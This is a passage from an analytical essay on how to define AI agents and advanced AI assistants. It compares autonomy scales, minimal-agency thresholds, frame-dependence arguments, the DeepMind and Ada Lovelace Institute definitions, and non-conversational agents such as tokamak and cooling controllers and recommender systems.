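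Newer, more capable models have superseded both language models, so these profiles don't describe current products. The comparison still shows that tools can alter a profile without changing the underlying model. For example, an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both run on the same model and would choose the same trades.

The levels are ranks, and a step in generality may not add as much agency as a step in autonomy, so the total of each row doesn't measure a system's degree of agency. ChatGPT-3.5 would total 10 and AlphaGo only 7, although AlphaGo needed less supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the levels. Some of the scores also depend heavily on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level for breaking goals into subgoals, while noting that it lacked the reasoning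 needed to do this for sufficiently complex requests.

Generality also seems to concern a different question from the other three. It helps to show what kind of agent a system is and how far its effects might spread, but a system that plays only one game, such as AlphaGo, can be as clearly an agent as a more general one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition they compare mentions generality.

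### The user's role and the minimum threshold

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. To isolate autonomy, they imagine repeatedly giving one agent, with a fixed model and tools, the same request to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

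At level 1, the user is an *operator*. The user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and proposes code. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps handing over the reading but keeping the data analysis. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over its work. At level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take direct control.

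The user has less to do at the top two levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adapts the scale for companies that assess their own AI systems and summarises these levels. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs permission in specified risky situations. At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can only monitor the agent.

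Since the model and tools are the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and not an automatic result of capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. For similar reasons, they separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but constantly asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy" for something close to this sense of agency, and they count autonomy as part of agency.

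Feng and colleagues' scale has no level 0 because it starts from systems that they count as agents. They define an agent broadly, as any software system that includes at least one AI model and acts within an environment. A level 1 system therefore qualifies, even though it takes no action until the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. If an agent must act without step-by-step direction, a level 1 system is a borderline case, because it decides how to do a task such as summarising a report, but the user decides what happens next at almost every point.

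A model by Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, from their *What is an agent?* (2025), does set a minimum. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model uses six properties in two groups. The following three are necessary for "minimal agency":

- Goal: the system pursues an objective.
- Perception: it receives information from its environment.
- Action: it can affect its environment.

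A system that lacks any of these is "non-agentic". To count as a full "agentic system", it must also have the following:

- Iteration: it perceives and acts in a repeated cycle.
- Adaptation: it changes its behaviour in response to feedback.
- Termination: it has a defined stopping condition.

Autonomy isn't one of the model's six properties. A system could have all six while a person approved each of its actions, so the model can't replace an autonomy scale like Feng and colleagues'. Their scale, however, doesn't show whether a system is an agent. Liu and colleagues use both, but only the autonomy level affects their risk rating.

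Termination seems to be the least essential condition. A program that monitors a power station around the clock may have no stopping condition, but adding one wouldn't make it more of an agent. A stopping condition is probably better understood as good engineering, since it keeps a system from running up costs or repeating a failed step forever. Adaptation also needs a more precise definition, since a language model with frozen parameters can still respond to what its user says. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* counts this as "contextual" adaptation, so an ordinary chatbot would meet the condition.

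Liu and colleagues relax the threshold for "knowledge assistants", such as a chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents. They hold that the action condition may not apply to these systems because they don't act on their environment, so a goal and perception are enough for minimal agency. This undermines the original model, in which a system without action is not an agent. It would be more consistent either to count an answer as an action, as Russell and Norvig do, or to accept that a system that only answers questions falls below the threshold.

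### Whether degrees leave a boundary

Someone might object that a threshold makes no sense if agency comes in degrees. The argument resembles an ancient puzzle about baldness. A man with a full head of hair isn't bald, and losing one hair never makes a man bald. Repeating that step thousands of times seems to prove that a man with no hair isn't bald. Similarly, an engineer could remove a Waymo car's abilities little by little until it was only a motion-sensitive light switch. If no single removal ended its agency, then either the switch is as much an agent as the car, or the car was never an agent.

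The conclusion about baldness is false, so reasoning of this form can't be trusted. Philosophers disagree about where it goes wrong, but a word can lack a sharp boundary and still clearly apply to some things and not to others. Chai and Railton give examples across the range of agency. A grain of sand tossed by a current isn't an agent. A light switch that responds to motion has a minimal form of agency, though hardly anyone would call it that. A sponge larva swims towards light, avoids threats and picks a spot on a reef to settle, and a robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are modest agents. Someone who disagreed about the larva could still agree about the grain of sand and the Waymo car.

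Some of the boundaries aren't vague in this way, because having none of a property differs from having a little of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goal complexity and efficacy, but they state that an entity with no goal, or with no influence on any environment, is not an agent. (Their table of impact levels nevertheless describes an "AI agent" that only observes, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.) Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, similarly proposes minimum requirements for being an agent and a spectrum above them. The spectrum covers how a system interacts with its environment, how it learns and adapts, how autonomous it is, how complex its goals are and how coherent its behaviour is over time.

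Where the range is continuous, people can choose a threshold to suit a purpose. People mature gradually, but many countries treat them as adults from the age of 18 because courts and shopkeepers need a rule they can apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest similar thresholds for "empowerment", a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. On a scale from 0 to 1, they suggest that a value between 0 and 0.33 could count as constrained impact, and that comprehensive impact could start at 0.67. The 0.67 cut-off is arbitrary, but it would let two assessors classify the same system in the same way.

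A threshold for agency that works for one purpose may be wrong for another. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* sets a high one for "agentic AI", which it associates with minimal human supervision, less predictable environments and the coordination of several agents. That might suit a policymaker worried about unsupervised systems, but it would be too high for a general definition of an AI agent, because it would exclude a simple program that trades one share on one exchange.

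### Agency and the observer's frame of reference

Choosing a threshold assumes that observers can agree on how much of each property a system has. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any such measurement depends on prior choices by the observer, which together they call a reference frame. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. This account comes largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009).
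2. The boundary depends on the frame. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one could treat as part of the person or part of the world. Likewise, one could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. Different boundaries can give the program a different best policy.
3. The source of an action depends on the frame. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their causal test, the answer can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
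4. Having a goal depends on the frame. An observer could describe any system as if it had a goal, even a rock that "wants" to convince everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't settle which goal is the real one. If every outcome has a reward of zero, for example, every action is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a system does. The observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
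5. Adaptation depends on the frame. Suppose a program always gives the same output for the same input. It adapts if any change of output counts, because different inputs can lead to different outputs. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts.
6. Agency consists of these properties together, so whether a system has agency also depends on the frame.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

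Abel and colleagues' argument may show that observers have to make choices, but it doesn't support their claim that the choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground. But a driver can't escape a speeding fine by choosing the car as the frame, because traffic law has good reasons to measure speed relative to the road. There could be equally good reasons to prefer some frames for agency. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing the frame that best explains or predicts what a system does. This would rule out the rock's supposed wish to convince people that it is a rock, because assuming such a wish adds nothing to the predictions of physics.

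Abel and colleagues could reply that reasonable frames sometimes give different answers even in apparently clear cases. If a Waymo car's driving policy stays fixed between software updates, the car raises the same question as the thermostat. An engineer who wants to predict what the car will do at the next junction has reason to count its response to traffic as adaptation. A researcher might instead want to know whether it would learn to cope with reversed steering, and would then have reason to count only a change in the rule. The two can therefore disagree about agency without disagreeing about any fact about the car. But once each specifies what they mean by adaptation, their answers can be right or wrong.

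The choice of system boundary matters most for products built on language models. If the restaurant-booking system is taken to include only the model, other software makes the booking. If it also includes the tools and the loop that runs them, the system makes the booking itself. The wider boundary is better for classifying products, because the user gives the task to the whole system, which carries it out.

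## What makes a system an advanced AI assistant

The restaurant-booking system, with its tools included, is an agent. A trading program is also an agent, but hardly anyone would call it an assistant, so an assistant must have some further feature. Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, have proposed a detailed account of that feature. So has the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies data and AI.

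DeepMind defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. Older assistants such as Siri and Alexa used narrow AI for particular jobs, like identifying the type of request a user had made. Gabriel and colleagues reserve "advanced" for newer assistants that run on foundation models.

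### An agent that converses

The first condition is that an assistant is an agent, meaning it can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. Gabriel and colleagues cite Russell and Norvig's textbook for this, but unlike the textbook, they exclude calculators, compilers and translation programs because these tools perform their tasks in a predetermined way. A calculator finding the square root of 144 runs a fixed procedure and displays 12. But the booking system first has to work out what information is missing, then ask the user or check the calendar. Gabriel and colleagues count these information-gathering steps as actions.

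The contrast works less well for translation programs. Many now run on neural networks that choose words to fit the context, and nobody fixed those choices in advance. Unlike the booking system, though, these programs do only one thing with whatever they receive. A typical one wouldn't write to an author to ask what an ambiguous sentence meant.

Gabriel and colleagues accept that AI assistants can do mental work for people, but they deny that an assistant is merely a collection of mental aids. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that when a person with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook in place of memory, the notebook is part of that person's mind, because its entries guide the person's behaviour much as beliefs guide other people's. One could likewise see an AI assistant as an outside part of the user's mind that remembers appointments and makes plans. But unlike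 a notebook, an assistant has enough autonomy to act against its user's wishes, for example by cancelling the user's other plans to make room for a dinner.

To make an advanced AI assistant safe, developers have to consider whether it will choose actions the user wants. If it were only an extension of the user's memory and didn't choose actions, the main concern would probably be whether it stored and retrieved information accurately.

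The second condition is a two-way natural-language interface. An assistant receives instructions in ordinary language, responds to them and asks for clarification. The language can be written, spoken or in Braille. A lamp that turns off when someone says "lights off" but never replies wouldn't meet this condition.

Gabriel and colleagues use the condition that users can interact in ordinary language to separate assistants from control systems, such as the software that plans a driverless car's movements. That software helps people, but it works with a restricted set of inputs and outputs. Ordinary language lets users express needs that no designer listed as an option. For example, someone could ask for a restaurant with soft furnishings because background noise interferes with a parent's hearing aid. It also lets people use advanced AI systems without the specialist knowledge these systems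 often require, although how many people benefit depends on which languages the assistant handles.

Whether a driverless taxi with a voice interface is an advanced AI assistant depends on which parts are counted as the system. The whole car might be one if passengers could discuss the route with it and change their plans on the way, but its motion-planning software alone would still not be.

The definition doesn't specify how fluent the conversation must be. Researchers built systems that booked restaurants through spoken dialogue long before today's language models. Most handled a single task and produced their sentences from templates and handwritten rules. Gabriel and colleagues expect that only systems based on large language models will have the language abilities they have in mind for advanced assistants. They present this as a prediction, so an equally capable assistant built on another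 technology could still meet the definition.

### Acting for the user

In the DeepMind definition, acting on a user's behalf means having bounded autonomy. The booking system can decide which websites to search, but it shouldn't decide that the user ought to save money and eat at home. This sense of "on behalf of" is weaker than legal representation, and a trading program arguably meets it by acting for the firm that runs it. The requirement to converse therefore excludes the program more clearly than this requirement does.

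The phrase "one or more domains" excludes very little, since any task belongs to some domain, but it makes clear that assistants can be specialists or generalists, as human assistants can. A physician assistant may specialise in surgery, while a chief executive's personal assistant may need to handle almost anything. Even a narrow AI assistant has considerable freedom in how it plans its work, and it may draw on general abilities to do so. For example, an assistant that handles only scheduling and correspondence still has to understand what people write.

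The last condition concerns the user's expectations, which limit an assistant more than instructions alone would. Gabriel and colleagues explain these expectations in terms of the user's credences, meaning how likely the user thinks the assistant is to use each possible strategy. The assistant should avoid strategies the user considers unlikely, because they would surprise the user.

Suppose a user asks for a table for six at eight o'clock, and the restaurant has none. The system could book a table for nine o'clock, try a similar restaurant nearby, or reserve two tables for three under different names. The user hasn't said which of these is acceptable. They might well foresee the first two, but would probably be surprised by the third.

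An assistant can meet expectations in two ways. It can follow norms that make its behaviour consistent and predictable, though these norms may change as the user learns what it can do. It can also check with the user before doing something unusual. For example, if it asks before booking two tables and the user agrees, the booking is no longer a surprise. Checking in lets the assistant use inventive solutions and lets the user correct it partway through a long task.

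However, an account based on credences captures only one of the two meanings of "expect". People can expect something by predicting it or by requiring it, as when a teacher expects pupils to be honest. Suppose a user has learned from experience that an assistant favours restaurants that pay for promotion. Another promoted restaurant wouldn't surprise this user, but few people would say the assistant was doing its job. Gabriel and colleagues come closer to the second meaning when they mention users' informed preferences about what assistants should and shouldn't do. The condition is more plausible if it covers both meanings.

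An assistant can meet its user's expectations and still behave unacceptably. A user might want it to reserve tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine at the last minute, which would satisfy the user but harm the restaurants. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of developers and society matter too, but leave them out of the definition.

### Personal, semi-personal and impersonal assistants

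The DeepMind definition mentions "the user", but an assistant doesn't have to serve only one person. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relationship:

- A personal assistant mainly helps one individual.
- A semi-personal assistant mainly helps a small, well-defined group, such as a family or the staff of a small business.
- An impersonal assistant helps anyone who meets some condition at the time, such as any customer who asks for help in a company's app.

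They are most interested in personal assistants but include all three.

Whether an assistant is personal or impersonal depends on who it helps, whereas personalisation is how far it adapts to that person. An impersonal assistant can personalise its behaviour, for instance by becoming more formal with a customer who writes formally. A personal assistant might belong to one user yet hardly adapt to them if it kept no record of earlier conversations.

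Some of the definition's conditions are harder to apply when several people share an assistant. One parent might expect the family's assistant to book restaurants without asking, while the other expects to be consulted about any large expense. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. The assistant could avoid surprising either parent by asking both, but that wouldn't help if they gave conflicting answers.

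Impersonal assistants may also act for the organisation that provides them rather than for the user. For example, an airline might provide an assistant for passengers whose flights it has cancelled. If a passenger asks for a refund, the assistant might offer a voucher because the airline prefers to give vouchers. The passenger is the user and receives some help, but the airline decides what the assistant may offer. Human sales assistants similarly help customers but work for the shop. The DeepMind definition describes assistants as acting on the user's behalf, which is different from just helping the user, yet it includes systems that may only do the latter. It therefore fits personal assistants better than customer-service ones. Gabriel and colleagues recognise, however, that the type of relationship may affect how much autonomy an assistant should have and which tasks it should perform.

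### Why the definition takes this form

Gabriel and colleagues made three choices about method before writing their definition. The first was to engineer a useful concept instead of analysing a term that people still use loosely. They wanted to pick out a class of systems that raise similar ethical and social questions, and to discuss those questions without first arguing over whether each example counted as an assistant.

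A good objection to such a definition would therefore show that it separates systems that raise the same questions. For example, people might become as dependent on a companion that only talks as on one that also runs errands.

The second choice was to define assistants by their function, which is roughly what their designers intend them to do, rather than by what they can do. One reason is that "assistant" normally names a social role when applied to people. Sales assistants' contracts require them to recommend products to customers. A shopper who recommends a coat to a stranger isn't a sales assistant, however good the advice. Defining assistants by function also excludes a fraudster's chatbot, because its designer built it to take its victims' money, even though it might be able to run errands for them.

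The other reason to define an AI assistant as a system whose function is to meet its user's expectations is that a system can then malfunction and still count as an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a different definition, on which an assistant is any AI system that performs tasks for its user in line with the user's expectations. Under that definition, a system that sent an email for its user in a way the user didn't expect would not be an assistant, which would make it harder to study the mistakes that assistants make.

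A functional definition also identifies systems that achieve the right result by the wrong means. A booking system that got a table by pretending to be a restaurant critic would have done what its designers wanted, but not in the way they intended. Gabriel and colleagues describe such a system as functioning improperly.

The email example is less decisive than it looks, because the rival definition in it refers to what a system does, whereas a capability is something a system can do. A system that can usually send emails as its user expects doesn't lose that capability by getting one wrong, so a careful capability-based definition could accept occasional mistakes. The malfunction argument is stronger when a system fails every time, because such a system might lack the capability altogether.

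Small changes in wording can obscure this choice. In February 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published accounts of AI risk, summarised the work of Gabriel and colleagues. Its summary defines assistants as agents that plan and carry out actions, omitting the original definition's words about function. Read literally, this makes successful performance part of being an assistant, contrary to the malfunction argument.

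The third choice was to leave out moral criteria, such as requiring an assistant to promote its user's well-being or help the user make better choices. Gabriel and colleagues give two reasons. Research on the ethics of assistants was at an early stage, so nobody had a well-developed account of how they ought to work. People could also reasonably disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue, and a descriptive definition lets them still discuss the same systems.

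Leaving morality out of the definition also keeps open some questions that a moral requirement would partly settle. If assistants had to promote well-being by definition, a product designed only to keep its user talking for as long as possible wouldn't be an assistant, and a researcher studying whether assistants harm their users would have to exclude some of the most worrying products.

### Faulty assistants and failed ones

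The DeepMind definition identifies an assistant by its function but an agent by its ability. Combining the two creates a difficulty that Gabriel and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a company builds a system to book tables, but it can't book any. Judged by its function, it looks like a faulty assistant. But an assistant has to be an agent, and an agent has to be able to act. If the system can't act, it isn't an agent, so it can't be an assistant, even a faulty one.

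The answer depends on what is wrong with the system. The table applies the definition to four possible faults.

| Fault | Can the system still perceive and act in pursuit of a goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It books a table for the wrong evening | Yes | Faulty assistant |
| A website's new layout defeats every attempt to book, but it keeps searching and trying other routes | Yes | Faulty assistant |
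| Its developers never connected it to any tools, and it tells every user that the table is booked | Only by replying to the user | Unclear: depends on whether replies are enough for agency |
| It displays the same list of telephone numbers whatever the user types | No | Not an assistant |

The malfunction argument works well for the first two faults. The email example is of the same kind, since the system acts, but badly. The argument doesn't help with the last fault, even though the company may have had the same intentions.

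Designers' intentions alone seem insufficient to make a system an agent. Defining "agent" functionally as well, as anything meant to perceive and act, would remove the difficulty by making all four products assistants. But it would also count a static list of telephone numbers as an agent if its designers had meant it to perceive and act. There is some precedent for a functional definition, because people still call a broken toaster a toaster. However, a wooden box with a slot glued on would be a failed attempt at a toaster rather than a broken one, even if its maker hoped it would make toast.

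Another solution would be to require every assistant to be able to do its job. That would exclude the system that failed because of the new website layout, but Gabriel and colleagues want to keep systems with that sort of malfunction in the category.

It seems better to treat agency as a minimum requirement and use function to decide which systems that meet it are assistants. A system must have some general ability to gather information, choose actions and carry them out. If it does, it is an assistant if its designers meant it to use those abilities for a user, even if it does so badly. A temporary obstacle needn't remove a general ability, just as a pianist can still play the piano when there isn't one in the room. The system with the new website layout likewise keeps its general ability, but the list of telephone numbers never had one.

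This reading fits most of what Gabriel and colleagues wrote, but it weakens one advantage they claim for a functional definition, which is that it keeps failures inside the category. Under this reading, the most complete failures still fall outside it. A user who arrives at a restaurant and finds no booking may not care whether a faulty assistant or a failed attempt at one is to blame. Someone who wanted to study every product sold as an assistant would need a broader category.

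### The Ada definition

The Ada Lovelace Institute's account changed over time. Its project page, *How can (A)I help?*, uses "AI assistant" broadly for a natural-language interface that interacts with a user in a human-like way and potentially takes actions for them. The word "potentially" makes acting for the user optional. Smakman's 2024 article uses almost the same wording and lists three ways in which newer assistants differ from Siri and Alexa. They interact in a more human-like way, so a user may find it hard to tell them from a person. They also remember more about the user and are designed to take more complex actions, such as filling in a form with several parts.

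The institute's later definition of an "Advanced AI Assistant" doesn't mention taking actions at all. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, gives the definition in these terms:

- The system runs on a foundation model.
- It can hold fluid conversations in natural language.
- It shows a high degree of personalisation.
- Its designers mean it to take on, convincingly, a role that a person would otherwise fill.

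The examples of such roles are therapists, lawyers, personal assistants and companions.

The institute used this category in a legal analysis with the law firm AWO that considered four hypothetical products. Only one, a personal assistant that manages a user's purchases and investments, clearly acts outside the conversation. The others are a source of emotional support, a legal adviser that helps people draft responses about housing or benefits, and a companion that discusses politics. Smakman calls all four "Assistants", so the institute evidently doesn't require an assistant to act outside the conversation.

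Agents and advanced AI assistants still overlap. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025), a news summary of the analysis, describes the institute's category as spanning "agentic AI tools such as the latest versions of chatbots". A 2025 policy brief by the think tank interface, produced in cooperation with the institute, distinguishes AI agents from text-only chatbots and says agents can do things such as order groceries and coordinate warehouse logistics. The two descriptions are compatible if the Ada definition covers both agents and systems that only converse, as long as they meet its other conditions. An agent that coordinates a warehouse without conversing with anyone would not meet the definition.

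The Ada definition combines a capability, fluent conversation, with a function, the human role that designers intend the system to fill. A system can therefore perform its role badly and still be an assistant. The emotional-support product in the legal analysis fails to detect that its user's mental health is getting worse, but it is still an assistant because its designers meant it to fill that role. A product designed to be a therapist would not qualify as an assistant if it couldn't hold a conversation.

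The requirement that a system take on a human role is easy to meet, because people have done so many kinds of work. Offices once employed people to do calculations, so even a pocket calculator does a job that a person would otherwise do, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't converse. The institute's legal report, as quoted in the law firm Wiggin's note *Advanced AI Assistants*, uses slightly narrower wording. It refers to human-like roles "in relation to their users", which describes a therapist or companion much better than a calculator.

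### How the two definitions differ

The definitions overlap considerably, since both describe systems that converse with people and help them. The main differences concern agency, personalisation and roles.

| Feature | DeepMind definition | Ada definition |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Not a stated condition, though expected in practice for advanced assistants | Required |
| Conversation | Two-way, in natural language | Fluid, in natural language |
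| Agency | Required | Not required |
| Personalisation | Possible to any degree | High |
| Role | Planning and carrying out actions for a user | A role that a person would otherwise fill |
| User's expectations | Meeting them is part of the assistant's function | Not mentioned |
| Impersonal assistants | Included | Included only if they also personalise enough |

These differences reflect what each group wanted to study. Gabriel and colleagues study a wide range of ethical questions, many of which arise because an assistant can plan and act with limited supervision. Smakman emphasises that people come to trust assistants and rely on them emotionally and practically. An assistant can also come to control which products, information and ideas its user sees. A system can have this kind of influence without acting outside a conversation, and it may have more if it knows the user well and seems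 like a therapist or a friend.

Neither definition is simply broader than the other. A booking system that runs on a language model and treats every request as if it came from a new user meets the DeepMind definition as an impersonal assistant, but it seems to fail the Ada definition because it doesn't personalise. A legal adviser that remembers a client's circumstances and explains their options meets the Ada definition, but it meets the DeepMind definition only if giving advice counts as carrying out actions on the client's behalf. A booking system that remembers one user's tastes and fills the role of a personal assistant meets both.

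In Smakman's definition, assistants "show" a high degree of personalisation, while in the version that Wiggin quotes, they "can show" high degrees of it. Under the stricter wording, a companion that knows almost nothing about a new user on the first day would become an assistant only after it had learned enough to adapt. A definition that covers products from the moment of sale needs the weaker wording.

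But the weaker wording may exclude very little. A language model can adapt to a user as soon as someone puts facts about that user into its prompt, so most systems that run on one can show some personalisation. It is harder to decide whether they can show a "high" degree, because neither version sets a threshold. If being able to use a few stored notes is enough, the booking system that treats every user as new could also qualify, since its developers could easily add such notes. The definitions would then mostly agree on personalisation and differ mainly on whether an assistant has to be an agent.

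## Agents that do not converse or personalise

Both definitions of an assistant require conversation, and the Ada definition also requires a high degree of personalisation. The conditions for being an AI agent include neither. An agent has to perceive an environment, act on it and pursue a goal without step-by-step direction. It can perceive through a magnetic sensor, act by changing a voltage, pursue a goal defined by a formula, and choose its actions without any information about the people it serves.

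So no single condition implies that an agent converses or personalises, but the four together might. Similarly, many numbers are even and many are prime, but only 2 is both. To rule this out, we need a system that meets all four conditions but neither converses nor personalises.

### Agents that control machines

The table lists five candidates. The restocking program is an invented example, and the others are real.

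| System | Inputs | Actions | Goal | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The position on the board | Placing a stone | Winning the game | DeepMind's researchers |
| Waymo's driving software | Data from cameras, radar and other sensors | Steering, braking and accelerating | Reaching the destination safely | Passengers and Waymo |
| Fusion controller | Magnetic measurements and targets | Setting the voltages of 19 coils | A plasma with the target current, position and shape | Physicists running an experiment |
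| Cooling controller | 50 sensor readings | Adjusting 12 controls, including on/off switches | Using as little energy as possible within set limits | A building's managers and occupants |
| Restocking program | Recorded sales and suppliers' prices | Placing orders | Keeping a shop in stock | The shop's owner |

The fusion controller is probably the clearest case. It works on a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the plasma in TCV, a Swiss tokamak. They specified their goals in a reward function, a formula that scores each moment by how close the plasma is to its targets. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator and then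 ran on the real machine without further tuning.

The network read the measurements and set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In one test, it had to change the plasma's current, stretch the plasma and move it vertically by 10 cm. The researchers considered 5 kA for the current and 2 cm for the shape to be reasonable accuracy goals, and the network's typical errors were 0.62 kA for the current and 0.75 cm for the shape. People chose the targets, and a conventional controller started the plasma, but nobody could have directed the network step by step at that speed.

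A similar controller also worked in conditions it had not been trained for. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several controllers on an American tokamak. One, trained for a plasma that received only short bursts of extra heating, still controlled a plasma under continuous and much stronger heating, though its errors were larger than usual until the operators switched the heating off.

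Someone who accepts Kenton and colleagues' causal test could object that the fusion network's parameters stay fixed during an experiment, so it would presumably not learn a new rule if the coils began to have the opposite effect. The cooling controller is less open to this objection. According to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), it considers about 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes and discards those it predicts would break a limit. It then usually chooses the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tries another to learn more. It also retrains every day on all the data so far, so its choices should gradually change if the equipment began to respond differently.

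Luo and colleagues tested the controller at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic, switching daily between it and the usual rule-based controller. Their controller saved about 9% of the energy at the university and 13% at the complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. It also says the controller recommends settings and returns control to the usual rules when none of its options is safe. The recommendations go to the building's management software, however, so no person has to approve each one.

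The cooling controller adapts to a building by learning from its data, but this isn't personalisation, because the controller responds to how much cooling the occupants need rather than who they are. AlphaGo similarly responds to its opponent's moves without using information about the opponent. A given board position is the same input whether a beginner or a champion is playing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that people have to start and end AlphaGo's games and deal with technical problems, but it chooses every move itself.

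The restocking program runs in the background and starts whenever a till records a sale. It estimates when the shop will run out of the product, compares suppliers and places an order. If one supplier has none left, the program tries another. Although an event triggers it, the program is an agent because it chooses what to do next and its orders change the stock levels it will read later.

### Recommender systems personalise without conversing

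None of these five systems personalises, but agents that don't converse can personalise extensively. A recommender system, for example, selects videos, news stories or products to show a particular person. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) treats it as an agent whose environment includes the user's behaviour. The system's inputs may include the user's location, past activity and ratings. It acts by choosing what to display, and its goal is often to maximise the click-through rate, the probability that the user will click. Whether the user clicks gives it more information for its next choice.

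Burr and colleagues model the choice as a calculation of expected utility, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, for example, that an online advertising system can show one of two advertisements and earns money only if the user clicks. One is for a running-shoe company that pays $2.00 per click, and the other is for a bookshop that pays $0.80.

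| User | Expected income from the shoe advertisement | Expected income from the book advertisement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often reads book reviews | 1% × $2.00 = 2.0 cents | 4% × $0.80 = 3.2 cents | Books |
| Often looks up running routes | 3% × $2.00 = 6.0 cents | 1% × $0.80 = 0.8 cents | Shoes |

The two users see different advertisements because the system has different information about them. Neither has told the system in words what they want, and it hasn't prompted them to. The advertisements may contain a lot of text, but users can only click or not click, so there is no conversation.

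It is less clear whom a recommender serves. According to Burr and colleagues, developers usually deploy recommenders to advance their own goals, such as increasing revenue. Those goals can coincide with the user's, since people often click on things they are glad to find. But a misleading headline can attract a click and then disappoint the reader. A recommender can therefore hold a lot of information about a person while acting mainly for someone else, so extensive personalisation isn't enough to make it that person's assistant.

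### Four combinations

Conversation and personalisation can occur together, separately or not at all. The table gives an agent for each combination.

| | Adapts to the particular user | Treats all users alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Converses in ordinary language** | A restaurant-booking system that remembers its user's tastes | A restaurant-booking system that treats every user as new |
| **Does not converse** | A video recommender | The fusion controller |

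Personalisation comes in degrees, so some systems would fall near the line between the columns. For example, a booking system that treats every user as new still takes account of what someone tells it during a conversation. A system can also start to personalise, and so move from one column to the other, without any change in how people communicate with it. A driverless car would do this if it recorded that a regular passenger felt sick when it braked hard, and then braked more gently for that passenger.

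Every cell in the table contains an agent, so being an agent doesn't determine whether a system converses or personalises. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents on four dimensions, and neither feature is among them. The table is also evidence against treating conversation and personalisation as signs of a single social ability, because a recommender personalises a great deal but doesn't converse.

### Language inside the system

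Many recent agents run on language models, so someone might object that language is now part of being an agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes a typical design, in which the language model produces a plan before the system chooses each action. The plan may be in plain English even if nobody reads it.

Arunkumar and colleagues contrast this design with reinforcement-learning agents, which usually can't interact flexibly in natural language. They still call these systems agents, so they treat language as a feature of one kind of agent rather than a requirement for all. Even in the newer kind, using language internally is different from communicating with the person the system serves.

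Feng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can call on a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. An agent that works for another in this way is often called a sub-agent. Suppose a patient asks the chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot sends the medicines' names to the medical agent, which searches several databases, compares the results and returns an answer. The chatbot then explains the answer to the patient.

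The patient converses only with the chatbot. The developers could replace the English messages between the two programs with numerical codes without the patient noticing, but the patient couldn't use the chatbot if its replies were in code. The developers may also have written the medical agent's standing instructions in English, but the agent receives them once and never replies, so they aren't a conversation either.

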